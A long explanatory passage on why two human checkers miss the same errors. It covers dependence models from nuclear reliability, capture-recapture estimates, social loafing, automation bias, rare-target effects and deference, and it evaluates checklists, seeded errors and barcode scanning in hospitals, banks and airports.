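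This reasoning works best when both people produce an answer, because the error then escapes only if both reach the same wrong answer or misread the comparison. Suppose that two nurses each miscalculate one dose in 20, independently of each other, and that their wrong answers match in one out of ten cases when both are wrong. The chance of a matching error is then:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00025

That is one dose in 4,000. But many checkers only inspect finished work and don't produce their own answer. One person may misplace a decimal point, and small print may then cause two checkers to miss it. ISMP's distinction therefore applies more to whether two people will make the same error than to whether they will both miss it.

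*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) makes a similar distinction for nuclear power plants. SPAR-H is a method for estimating how often plant operators make errors. An operator who presses the wrong button but understands the situation is no more likely than usual to make another error. An operator who has misunderstood the situation will probably keep making errors until new information corrects the misunderstanding. A different crew may not help, because it may share the first crew's beliefs about the plant.

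Whaley and Kelly illustrate this with a shut-down reactor that was losing cooling water through a valve. The operators noticed and stopped the leak within 17 minutes. In an imagined version, they refuse to believe instruments showing that the water level is falling. Eventually the pumps begin to malfunction and set off alarms. Whaley and Kelly think the alarms would be enough to make the operators reassess the situation, so they treat the next action as independent of the earlier failure. This depends on the operators believing the alarms, and Whaley and Kelly warn that information has no effect if people explain it away. The Revlon payment fits their account, since the checker who had approved it found the error once he could see where the money had gone.

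Two people may also miss the same errors because they work in the same conditions. Suppose each checker misses 20% of errors on quiet shifts and 60% on busy ones, and half of the errors occur on each kind of shift. Each checker misses 40% of errors on average, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 16%. But because they work the same shift, both miss 4% of errors on quiet shifts and 36% on busy ones, an average of 20%.

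The statistician R. G. Easterling gives the general method in an appendix to a 1980 draft handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). He separates direct dependence, in which one person's performance affects another's, from common-cause dependence, in which the same conditions affect both. Procedural independence removes much of the direct dependence but not the common causes. To account for both kinds, Easterling calculates the chance of a double failure under each set of conditions and averages the results, weighting each by how often those conditions occur. He acknowledges that analysts will rarely have data for all these probabilities.

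### Five levels of dependence

When analysts lack such data, they can use a simpler method from the finished handbook. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983) defines five levels of dependence between two tasks. The formulas below use the basic error rate *q*, which is the chance of failing at the second task considered alone, to calculate the chance of failing at it after failing at the first. The last two columns apply the formulas to two checkers who each miss 10% of errors.

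| Dependence | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed | With *q* = 0.1 | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *q* | 10% | 1.0% |
| Low | (1 + 19*q*) ÷ 20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*q*) ÷ 7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *q*) ÷ 2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

The three intermediate formulas move the error rate about 5%, 15% and 50% of the way from its basic value to 1. Swain and Guttmann chose these distances by judgement. According to the 1980 draft, an earlier version with steps of about 25%, 50% and 75% made low dependence too different from zero dependence. They also rejected a logarithmic scale because it made double failures seem unbelievably rare. In the draft, they called the values interim and doubted that anyone would fully solve the problem.

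Even low dependence makes a large difference when errors are rare. If two people each fail three times in 1,000 and their errors are independent, the chance that both fail is nine in a million. With low dependence, it is about 160 in a million, almost 18 times as high.

The draft applies the levels to inspections in which staff walk around a plant looking for faults. If two people do this together without a checklist, the draft assumes complete dependence, so the second person adds nothing. If one reads from a checklist while the other checks, it assumes high dependence and a small improvement, mainly because the pair is more likely to use the list properly. The draft also notes that someone rechecking a tax form will probably misunderstand an ambiguous instruction again, so it recommends assuming high or complete dependence for such errors.

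The three experiments on spreadsheets, software and medication come fairly close to what the formula for high dependence predicts:

| Experiment | Checkers | Caught by one | Predicted with zero dependence | Predicted with high dependence | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, spreadsheet | 3 | 63% | 95% | 83% | 83% |
| Inspectors, software | 3 | 23% | 54% | 40% | 44% |
| Nurses, 2026 trial | 2 | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.5% | 77.7% |

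The handbook's formulas were designed for plant operators who seldom fail, so this agreement does not validate the handbook. The nurses' result may also include reduced effort, which is not part of the definition of dependence. But the comparison gives a rough idea of how much simple multiplication can overstate the value of additional checkers.

The formulas can also produce impossible results when two checkers have different error rates. Herberger and Boring (2016) point out in *Human Failure Event Dependence* that complete dependence can then violate the rules of probability. High dependence can too. Suppose the first checker misses 40% of errors and the second misses 10%. Under the high-dependence formula, the second misses 55% of the errors the first missed, so both miss 22% of all errors. That is impossible, because the second checker misses only 10% in total.

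Herberger and Boring also criticise the handbook for leaving out negative dependence, in which one failure makes another less likely. Two checkers with different strengths can produce it. Suppose a file contains equal numbers of wrong sums and wrong audit methods. A junior auditor misses 20% of the wrong sums and 80% of the wrong methods, and a manager does the reverse. Each misses half of all errors, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 25% of errors and the pair would catch 75%. But for either kind of error, the chance that both miss is 0.20 × 0.80, or 16%, so the pair would catch 84%.

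Analysts have since developed methods that examine each situation more closely. The NRC now has a model that accounts for how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. Yet *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) states that traditional methods typically still use predefined levels or multipliers, and proposes a network of linked probabilities instead.

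### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two checkers who keep separate lists can also estimate how many errors both of them missed. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 errors are on both lists. The second checker found 24 of the 40 errors that the first found, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the errors in the document, the total is 50, because 30 is 60% of 50. The two lists contain 46 different errors, so both checkers missed about four.

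Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, credits this estimate to the mathematician George Pólya, who described it in 1975. If the checkers find *a* and *b* errors, with *c* in common, then:

Estimated total = *a* × *b* ÷ *c*

Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, gives the matching formula for the errors that both checkers missed:

Estimated errors remaining = (*a* − *c*) × (*b* − *c*) ÷ *c*

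The method is a form of capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and counting the marked ones in a later catch. The method is older than Pólya's version. A 1976 editorial, quoted in Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, traces the estimate to a 1949 article by Chandra Sekar and Deming and mentions its use in demography.

The estimate is too low if the checkers tend to find the same errors. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard errors, each checker finds 63, and they have about 47 in common. The estimated total is 63 × 63 ÷ 47, or about 84, although there are 100 errors. The checkers have found 79 between them, so they would expect about five more, but 21 remain. A large overlap lowers the estimate of how many errors remain, but here the overlap is large partly because both checkers find the easy ones.

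*Confidence in Page Algorithm*, written for Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer project that turns printed books into digital texts, warns of the same bias. *The hazards of optimal proofreading* (Tierney, 1983) criticises a related model that gave every misprint the same chance of detection. It finds that the model's conclusions can be extremely misleading if some misprints are harder to detect than others.

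Copying causes an even larger bias. If the second checker copies the first one's list of 40 errors, then *a*, *b* and *c* are all 40, and the estimated number remaining is zero, however many errors both have missed. When checkers have different strengths, they find fewer of the same errors, so the estimate is too high.

A hospital or bank that wants to use this method must therefore record what each person found before they confer. Most second checks don't produce such records, because the first person corrects any errors she notices before passing the work on. The second person never sees those errors, so there is no overlap to count. The estimate is also unreliable when few errors appear on both lists. If two checkers find ten errors each, the estimated total is 100 when they have one error in common and 50 when they have two. When they have none in common, the formula divides by zero and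 gives no estimate.

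## Why people check less when responsibility is shared

Two people can miss the same errors without influencing each other. But knowing that somebody else is also checking can change how carefully each person looks. People often call this complacency, but the word covers several failures with different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Four causes and how to tell them apart

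Social loafing is the tendency of people to put less effort into a task when others share responsibility for it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and it can affect someone who works alone. In habitual checking, a person goes through the motions of a check but takes in little of what is on the page. The rare-target effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

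A signed file with an undetected error looks the same whichever of these caused the miss. To tell the causes apart, researchers have to change one condition and keep the others constant.

| Cause | What to compare | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Social loafing | People who do a task alone and people who share it | Less checking when shared, but not when each person's own results count |
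| Automation bias | One person with and without an automated aid | More misses of the events that the aid fails to flag |
| Habitual checking | Where and how long people look, and what they find | Normal searching but fewer errors found |
| Rare-target effect | The same task with frequent and with rare errors | More misses and fewer false alarms when errors are rare |

Few experiments isolate a single cause this neatly, and some results fit two or three of them.

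### Sharing a monitoring task

The best evidence of social loafing in checking comes from simulated chemical plants at the Technical University of Berlin. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people did three tasks at once. One was to supervise an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers, and to verify each diagnosis by clicking on two readings. Some participants were solely responsible for this, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation was verifying the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

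People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Over the 48 minutes, people working alone gradually checked a little more, and people with a partner a little less. In the pairs, at least one partner checked 125 diagnoses on average. If both partners had checked at the solo rate of 78% and skipped diagnoses independently, that number would have been about 137. Loafing therefore roughly halved the benefit of adding a partner. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, but 36 people are too few to conclude that the partner added nothing.

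The automated system never failed in that experiment, so the researchers could count checks but not caught errors. Dietlind Cymek's later study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and as pairs they did no better than individuals. People who shared the task but expected individual feedback after the session checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and as pairs they did better than individuals.

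Automation bias can't explain this pattern, because every group supervised the same kind of automated system. The groups differed only in whether they shared the task and whether they expected feedback. The participants who expected feedback hadn't yet received any, so the prospect of someone looking at their individual results must have restored their effort.

### Seeing the first checker's verdict

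Nurses, bank employees and mammogram readers usually check one after the other, and the second person often knows what the first decided. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises a 2022 test of this arrangement by Cymek and Manzey, again with participants who had several tasks at once. Second checkers who did not see the first verdict worked as hard as people checking alone. Those who saw the verdicts of a very reliable first checker verified much less and missed more of the defects that the first checker had overlooked. They did not put the saved effort into the task they alone were responsible for. First checkers did not reduce their effort in either arrangement, and even pairs whose second checker saw the first verdict found more defects than one person.

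Cymek then tested whether the same happens when people have only one task. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in 10% of the images. The images were blurred, and participants moved a small sharpening window over them with the mouse, so the computer recorded which parts they uncovered and for how long.

In the blinded experiment, the 60 participants showed no sign of loafing. First inspectors found 50% of the letters, second inspectors 46% and people working alone 40%, and these differences may be due to chance. Pairs found 71%, close to the 73% expected from the first and second inspectors' detection rates if their misses were statistically independent. They came much closer to independence than the nurses and students described earlier. However, the two people in a pair never worked together. Their computers were not connected, and Cymek combined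 the results of two strangers afterwards, so neither could talk the other out of a correct suspicion.

In the unblinded experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw scripted marks that they believed came from a partner. The marks were all correct for the first 240 images and then stopped, as if the partner had tired, which left nine letters unmarked. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors spent 8.9, and people working alone spent 7.6. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. Second inspectors found 34% of the nine unmarked letters, about the same as the 36% found by people working alone.

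The evidence that seeing a partner's verdict makes people put in less effort is strong for busy participants but weak for those with a single task. Cymek suggests that a heavier workload may encourage people to save effort wherever a partner seems to have the task covered. The two sets of experiments also differed in other ways, so workload is a plausible but unproven explanation for the difference.

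The first inspectors in the unblinded experiment may even have tried harder than people working alone, since they knew a partner would see their marks. They spent 1.3 seconds longer on each image, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

The first checker's actual performance seems to matter more than a reputation for skill. In one experiment that Cymek describes, people looked for cracks and other flaws in ultrasonic images of a copper part that an inspector had already checked. Telling some of them that the inspector was highly experienced made no difference to how many flaws they found, probably because they could see that the inspector had caught only 66% of them. In another experiment, people who checked documents second spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague, but not after a less reliable one. If this holds at work, second checkers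 relax most when their colleague is good and has left the fewest errors to catch.

### When a machine raises the alarm

The psychologist Linda Skitka tested automation bias in a simplified flight simulator. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, she describes 80 students who kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six of the 100.

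Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. None of the students had a human partner, so social loafing between people can't explain the difference. The events were equally frequent for both groups, but unannounced events were rare for students with the aid.

The aid also gave six false instructions, which the students could have recognised from the gauges or the map. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six, although they knew that those instruments were always right and that the aid was not. Students on average thought the aid less reliable than it was, so blind faith in it doesn't explain this. Over all 100 events, students with the aid still responded correctly more often than those without it (89 against 84), but they did much worse when the aid failed.

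In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested whether a second person helps. They compared 48 students working alone with 48 crews of two, all with the aid. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six false instructions, and crews did no better than individuals on either measure. A displayed reminder to verify had no effect. Participants who were told about automation bias and the errors it causes followed an average of 2.59 false instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they didn't miss fewer events.

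The crew experiment shows that adding a second person does not always protect against automation bias, but the second person was at a disadvantage. The co-pilot also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, and only the pilot could press the response buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed something had to tell the pilot in time. The researchers did not measure how often each person looked at the gauges, so loafing, distraction or poor communication could each explain the crews' failures.

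Accountability worked well in the simulated chemical plant, but its effect on professional pilots was less clear. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, and this made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

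### Looking without seeing

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) used a robot as the first checker. The analysis covered 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected, with red marks around defects. The robot's inspection was staged. The marks covered 91 of the 96 defects, and the five unmarked defects were all among the last 80 boards.

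Students working after the robot found an average of 3.30 of those five defects (66%), while students working alone found 4.23 (85%). Yet both groups uncovered about the same area of the boards, took about the same time, and said they had tried hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues infer that the students with the robot kept up the physical routine but paid less attention to what they uncovered.

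The finding is less secure than it looks, because the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would put it slightly above the usual limit of 0.05. It is also unclear whether the students made less effort because they had a partner or trusted the marks because a machine had made them. Telling these explanations apart would require a third group that saw the same marks but believed a person had made them. In *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023), Onnasch predicts larger losses in long, routine shifts with little feedback, but the experiment lasted only about 90 minutes and used students.

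Brian Toft and Hugo Mascie-Taylor had earlier proposed a similar explanation for failed double-checks in hospitals, which they called involuntary automaticity. Toft and Gooderham (2009) explain in *Involuntary automaticity* that skilled people do familiar tasks without attending to each step, which is useful when driving. Someone who reads out the same safety checklist many times a day, under pressure and short of time, may start to do that automatically too but, unlike a driver on a familiar road, doesn't realise it. Both checkers complete every line of the protocol, believe they are concentrating, and see what they expect to see.

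Toft and Gooderham discuss Lisa Norris, a 15-year-old with a brain tumour who received 19 consecutive overdoses of radiotherapy in Glasgow in 2006. They argue that working conditions in her hospital resembled those that promote involuntary automaticity, and that staff who had warned their managers about such conditions should be able to use this as a legal defence. The case can't show that automaticity caused the error, because nobody measured what the staff were attending to, and hurried staff who knowingly skipped a step could have left the same records.

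Laboratory evidence suggests that people can look at information without taking it in. Cymek and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people using an automated assistant opened the information they needed to detect its error, but missed the error and afterwards had no idea what the information was. Pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues sometimes remembered seeing instrument readings that fitted their decision but had not been there. A checker who tells an investigator that she really looked may therefore be honest but wrong.

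Habitual checking may need a different remedy from loafing. Someone who loafs has decided to save effort and can decide to try harder, but someone whose checking has become habitual believes she is already concentrating, so she sees no reason to. A person who answers an AI agent's permission prompts all day could have the same problem.

### Errors that almost never occur

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in artificial baggage scans. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets they missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. The volunteers searched alone and without a machine's advice, so neither social loafing nor automation bias explains the increase.

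Many later experiments found the same effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rare has raised miss rates from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible. People miss extremely rare targets even more often. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* (Association for Psychological Science) describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

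Caruso and colleagues describe two decisions that shift when targets become rare. People demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they may give up each search sooner, so false alarms usually fall while misses rise. Their ability to tell a target from a harmless object hardly changes, whereas inattention would reduce it. Some misses may also be slips by people who have pressed the "nothing there" button so often that they press it too quickly.

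A first check can make the second checker miss a larger share of errors, because it leaves fewer to find. Suppose that 10% of prescriptions contain an error and the first checker finds and corrects 90% of those errors. Only 1% of the prescriptions that reach the second checker are then wrong. The better the first checker is, the rarer the remaining errors are, and the larger the share of them the second checker is likely to miss. By contrast, when two mammogram readers examine the same images without seeing each other's verdicts, cancer is equally common in the images each of them reads.

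The rare-target effect may therefore account for some of what looks like loafing in the Berlin experiments. Students working alone found defects on about a quarter of the circuit boards, while students working after the robot saw 240 boards before the first unmarked defect appeared. The second inspectors of the simulated mammograms had the same experience, and they raised only 0.42 false alarms each, compared with 1.58 for people working alone. The rare-target effect would lead to fewer false alarms, but it would also lead to more misses, and these inspectors didn't miss noticeably more letters. Neither experiment included a group working alone with equally few targets to find, which would help to settle the question.

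Searching in pairs did not help people find more rare targets in Wolfe's laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists this among several remedies that he and his colleagues tried, along with forcing people to respond more slowly. The only remedy that raised detection was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also caused more false alarms.

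Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that "nothing there" was correct. The 2018 monitoring experiment is consistent with this, because its participants only expected a report on their own performance at the end. But a manager who tells checkers the outcome of every item to prevent loafing could make them miss more rare errors.

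### Deference to senior colleagues

A checker who notices an error may still say nothing because the person who made it is senior. More attention would not help, since the checker has already seen the error. Zhao and colleagues report that junior nurses hesitated even to ask senior nurses for a check, because they worried about annoying them or appearing to question their expertise.

*The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety*, a review of earlier research, describes newly qualified nurses who felt obliged to go along with unsafe practices for fear of "rocking the boat". Nurses and pharmacists also said that the perceived power of doctors kept them from reporting doctors' mistakes.

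Besides rank, the need for colleagues' cooperation can keep people silent. *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns* describes an infection-control nurse who noticed a couple of doctors in an intensive care unit wearing watches, which the rules prohibited. She told the researcher that she sometimes said nothing because she needed the staff to keep cooperating with her. A count of the problems she raised would record this violation as a miss, even though she had detected it.

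These studies rely on interviews and observation, so they show that deference happens but not how many errors it lets through. Researchers could measure this by having checkers write down their findings privately before speaking to the colleague, varying the colleague's rank, and comparing what the checkers wrote with what they told the colleague. The Berlin experiments don't measure this, because participants reported errors by clicking on a screen and never had to contradict anyone in person.

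### Can a second check make safety worse?

If sharing responsibility reduces effort, adding a person could in principle reduce safety. Scott Sagan made this argument in 2004 about guards at nuclear facilities. As Cymek, Jahn and Manzey summarise his calculation, if each new person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

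Suppose that one person working alone catches 90% of errors, and each additional person lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. If misses are independent, two people catch 75% each and 94% together, and four catch 45% each and 91% together. Five catch 30% each and only 83% together.

For a pair, the point at which the second person does harm is easy to calculate. Let *s* be the share of errors that one person catches alone and *p* the share that each partner catches when they work as a pair. If their misses are independent, the pair catches 1 − (1 − *p*)², which is less than *s* when:

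*p* < 1 − √(1 − *s*)

| One person alone catches | Pair does worse if each partner catches less than | Drop required |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 41% |
| 66% | 42% | 37% |
| 90% | 68% | 24% |
| 99% | 90% | 9% |

Two people who each put in less effort can still catch more errors than one person working alone, but the better they are at checking, the less effort they can lose before that benefit disappears. The 25% loss in the 2018 experiment would cancel the benefit of a partner if people working alone caught about 89% of failures. A smaller loss would cancel it if partners tend to miss the same errors.

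None of the experiments described here found that pairs did significantly worse than one person. Pairs in the 2018 experiment and the flight crews did no better than individuals. Pairs in the sequential experiments did clearly better. The result closest to showing harm came from early-career nurses, who caught fewer errors in pairs than alone, but that difference may be due to chance.

A second check could also do harm by making the person whose work is checked less careful. If the second checker catches a third of the errors that reach her, as in the 2026 nurse trial, the number reaching her would have to rise by more than half before more errors reached patients than with no second check. The laboratory experiments can't test whether people become less careful in this way, because the researchers planted the errors and so fixed their number in advance.

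Strong faith in double-checks would make such carelessness more likely. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that cancer nurses believe very strongly that double-checks are effective, regardless of experience or training. The survey didn't measure whether nurses with more faith in the second check prepared drugs less carefully. Testing this would require counting their errors before anyone else checked their work, both when they expected a second check and when they didn't.

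## Design features that raised detection

The best-supported ways to improve a second check are to change what the checker looks at or to tell her that someone will examine her results. The table ranks eight features by strength of evidence. Measurements from working hospitals and screening programmes count for more than laboratory results, and experiments count for more than individual cases. Rank doesn't indicate effect size, and the largest improvement in the table comes from a simulation with only ten nurses.

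| Feature | Evidence | Setting | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine compares codes on the drug and the patient | Errors other than wrong timing fell from 11.5% to 6.8% of doses | Hospital wards | Arrived together with electronic records; nurses often bypass the scanner |
| Blinded second checker | Readers found 83.1% of cancers with blinding and 75.5% without | Dutch breast screening | No gain in sensitivity in England |
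| Individual feedback | Pairs who expected it found more failures than one person; other pairs did not | Laboratory | Unclear effect on professional pilots |
| Checklist item that names what to compare | Detection of wrong-patient errors rose from 15% to 80% | Simulated chemotherapy | Ten nurses; no clear gain for other errors |
| Seeded errors during normal work | Detection of rare targets rose from 68% to 76% | Laboratory | Helps only with the kinds of error planted |
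| Checkers with different expertise | Senior auditors found more wrong sums, managers more wrong methods | Audit experiments | Teams lost part of the benefit |
| Checks kept for selected cases | 29 errors per 100 doses with an optional double-check, 37 without | Hospital wards | Nurses chose which doses to check |
| A different source of information | Reconciliation exposed a payment that three people had approved | Citibank | Single cases, so no detection rate |

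### A checklist that names what to compare

White and colleagues compared two checklists in a 2010 simulation, one of the studies behind ISMP's advice. Ten nurses from an outpatient chemotherapy unit each checked 14 portable infusion pumps that a colleague, played by an actor, had programmed. They used the unit's existing checklist for seven pumps and a revised one for the other seven, while caring for their own patients and handling interruptions.

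| Seeded error | What the nurse had to do | Caught with old checklist | Caught with new checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | Compare wristband with drug label | 3 of 20 (15%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Wrong pump setting | Compare pump with drug label | 51 of 60 (85%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Label differs from order | Compare label with order | 9 of 20 (45%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Unsuitable order | Judge the order from her own knowledge | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

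Only the difference for wrong-patient errors was statistically significant. The old form mentioned the wristband in its general instructions, but nurses didn't routinely look at it. The new form had a separate item for comparing the name and record number on the wristband with those on the drug label, which required nurses to walk to the bedside. Much of the gain probably came from getting them to look at the wristband at all, because nothing else would have shown them that they had the wrong patient. Even with the extra trip, the check took an average of 1 minute 55 seconds with the new form, compared with 2 minutes 16 seconds with the old one, a difference that may be due to chance.

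The other results fit this explanation. Both forms listed the pump settings one by one, so the revision added little. Both forms also told nurses to compare the label with the order but not which details to compare, and nurses missed about half of the errors at this step.

To prevent confirmation bias, the researchers had also rearranged the new form so that nurses would copy the pump's settings before seeing the order, but this didn't raise detection. The researchers concluded that they had only moved the bias to a later step, when nurses compared the completed form with the order and could again see what they expected to see.

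The new form ended with a reminder to stop and ask whether the order made sense, but nurses caught none of the unsuitable orders. Anyone who looks can see a wrong wristband, but recognising an unsuitable order takes knowledge of chemotherapy and of that patient. White and colleagues suggest separating these judgements from the long series of comparisons, since it may be unrealistic to expect nurses to switch between the two. ISMP's own model checklist includes both, with questions about pump settings and about whether the drug suits the patient's diagnosis.

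The size of the improvement is uncertain with only ten nurses. The published totals are 49 and 71 errors caught out of 130, but the categories add up to 63 and 76, so at least one of the counts must be wrong. Still, an improvement from 3 to 16 out of 20 is large enough to justify an easy change to a form.

### Planting errors to measure and maintain attention

Airports face an extreme version of the rare-error problem, because a baggage screener may work for years without seeing a bomb. Many therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags. When a screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake threat in the image.

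These seeded errors give airports a continuous estimate of each checker's detection rate, which hospitals and banks lack. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) tested how good that estimate is, using about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The target was to insert a fake threat into 2.9% of bags.

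The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of the 1,184 tests analysed. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake images (a typical difference between screeners) had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item. For an average screener, that would raise detection from 79% to about 85%.

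A score based on a few images depends heavily on luck. Its reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill, and it rises with the number of images according to the Spearman–Brown formula:

New reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of the shorter test, and *k* is how many times longer the new test is. In the first half-year, 93 images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Reaching 0.8, the recommended minimum for decisions about individuals, took 159 images, or 1.71 times as many:

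1.71 × 0.7 ÷ (1 + 0.71 × 0.7) = 0.80

By the last half-year, it took 324 images, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer. Scores had risen so close to the maximum that they no longer separated good screeners from very good ones. This matters because European rules require airports to retrain screeners whose scores are too low. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

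A smaller organisation would struggle to collect enough data. If 2.9% of items contain a seeded error, a checker must examine about 3,400 items to see 100 of them. A bank employee who checks 50 payments a day would take about 14 working weeks. The bank would also have to block every seeded payment automatically, in case the checker approved it. The hit rate does not count false alarms, so an employee could score perfectly by rejecting every payment.

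Fake threats must also look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images containing fake threats. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it placed the threat in a bag. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons. The covert tests are somewhat reassuring, because the scores still predicted performance on real items.

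Planting errors may also improve detection. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes newly trained airport officers who searched five sets of bags. They were better at finding prohibited items in the fourth set, where such items were common, and the improvement carried over to the fifth set, where the items were rare again.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a version closer to airport practice. Students searched for rare letters among similar shapes, with extra targets scattered through the task. In one experiment with 32 students, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, which removed about a quarter of the misses. False alarms did not rise noticeably.

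But the benefit depended on planting the right kind of target. When students had to look for both T and O but the researchers planted only one of them, students did not get better at detecting the other. Eye tracking showed that they inspected about as many shapes as before, but looked sooner at those that resembled the letter planted most often. A hospital that planted only wrong doses might therefore make its nurses better at finding wrong doses without helping them notice a wrong patient.

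Seeded errors are not a proven replacement for a second person. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested two procedures with about the same workload, using simulated tumours. In one, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. The second procedure led to more hits but also more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in telling tumours from harmless shapes. Only seven pairs took part, so the study could have missed a small advantage for either method.

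### Replacing the second nurse with a scanner

With barcode scanning, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and a computer compares both with the order. This automates the comparison part of a second check, so fatigue and expectation don't affect it. ISMP considers scanning more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the drug, dose and patient, but says a second nurse may be better for checking pump settings and catching mixed-up infusion lines. In White's study, nurses caught at least 80% of wrong pump settings, which supports this division of work.

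The best-known measurement is in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon et al., 2010). Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses at an academic medical centre that was introducing bar-code scanners. Errors other than wrong timing occurred in 11.5% of doses without the scanners and 6.8% with them, a 41% reduction. The rate of these non-timing errors that could have harmed a patient fell by about half, from 3.1% to 1.6%.

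The hospital introduced the scanners together with an electronic medication record, and the researchers didn't assign wards at random. Some of the improvement may have come from the new record or other changes at the hospital. The 41% may include errors that scanning prevented as well as errors it caught, so it isn't a detection rate.

Results elsewhere vary. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings*, a 2025 research protocol, summarises four systematic reviews, which suggest that scanning may reduce errors in drug, dose, patient and route but has little effect on timing errors. The protocol attributes the variation partly to how hospitals introduce and use the systems.

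Nurses often don't use the scanners as intended. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) found workarounds in 66% of administrations. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* gives the example of a nurse who attaches a patient's barcode to another object because it is easier to scan there. The computer then confirms the patient's identity even though nobody has scanned the wristband.

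Workarounds were associated with more medication errors, but may not have caused all of the additional errors. A rushed nurse may be more likely both to skip a scan and to measure a dose wrongly. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020) found in a later analysis, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, that the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when a nurse had six or more patients as when she had five or fewer. If nurses with fewer patients used a workaround half the time, the busier nurses would use one about 85% of the time.

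Equipment problems are another cause. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interviews and observations, lists drugs and wristbands without working barcodes, too few devices and poor network connections. A nurse who has an urgent dose to give and an unreadable label has to work around the system. Replacing the second person with a machine removes some causes of missed errors, such as deference to a senior colleague, but adds new ones.

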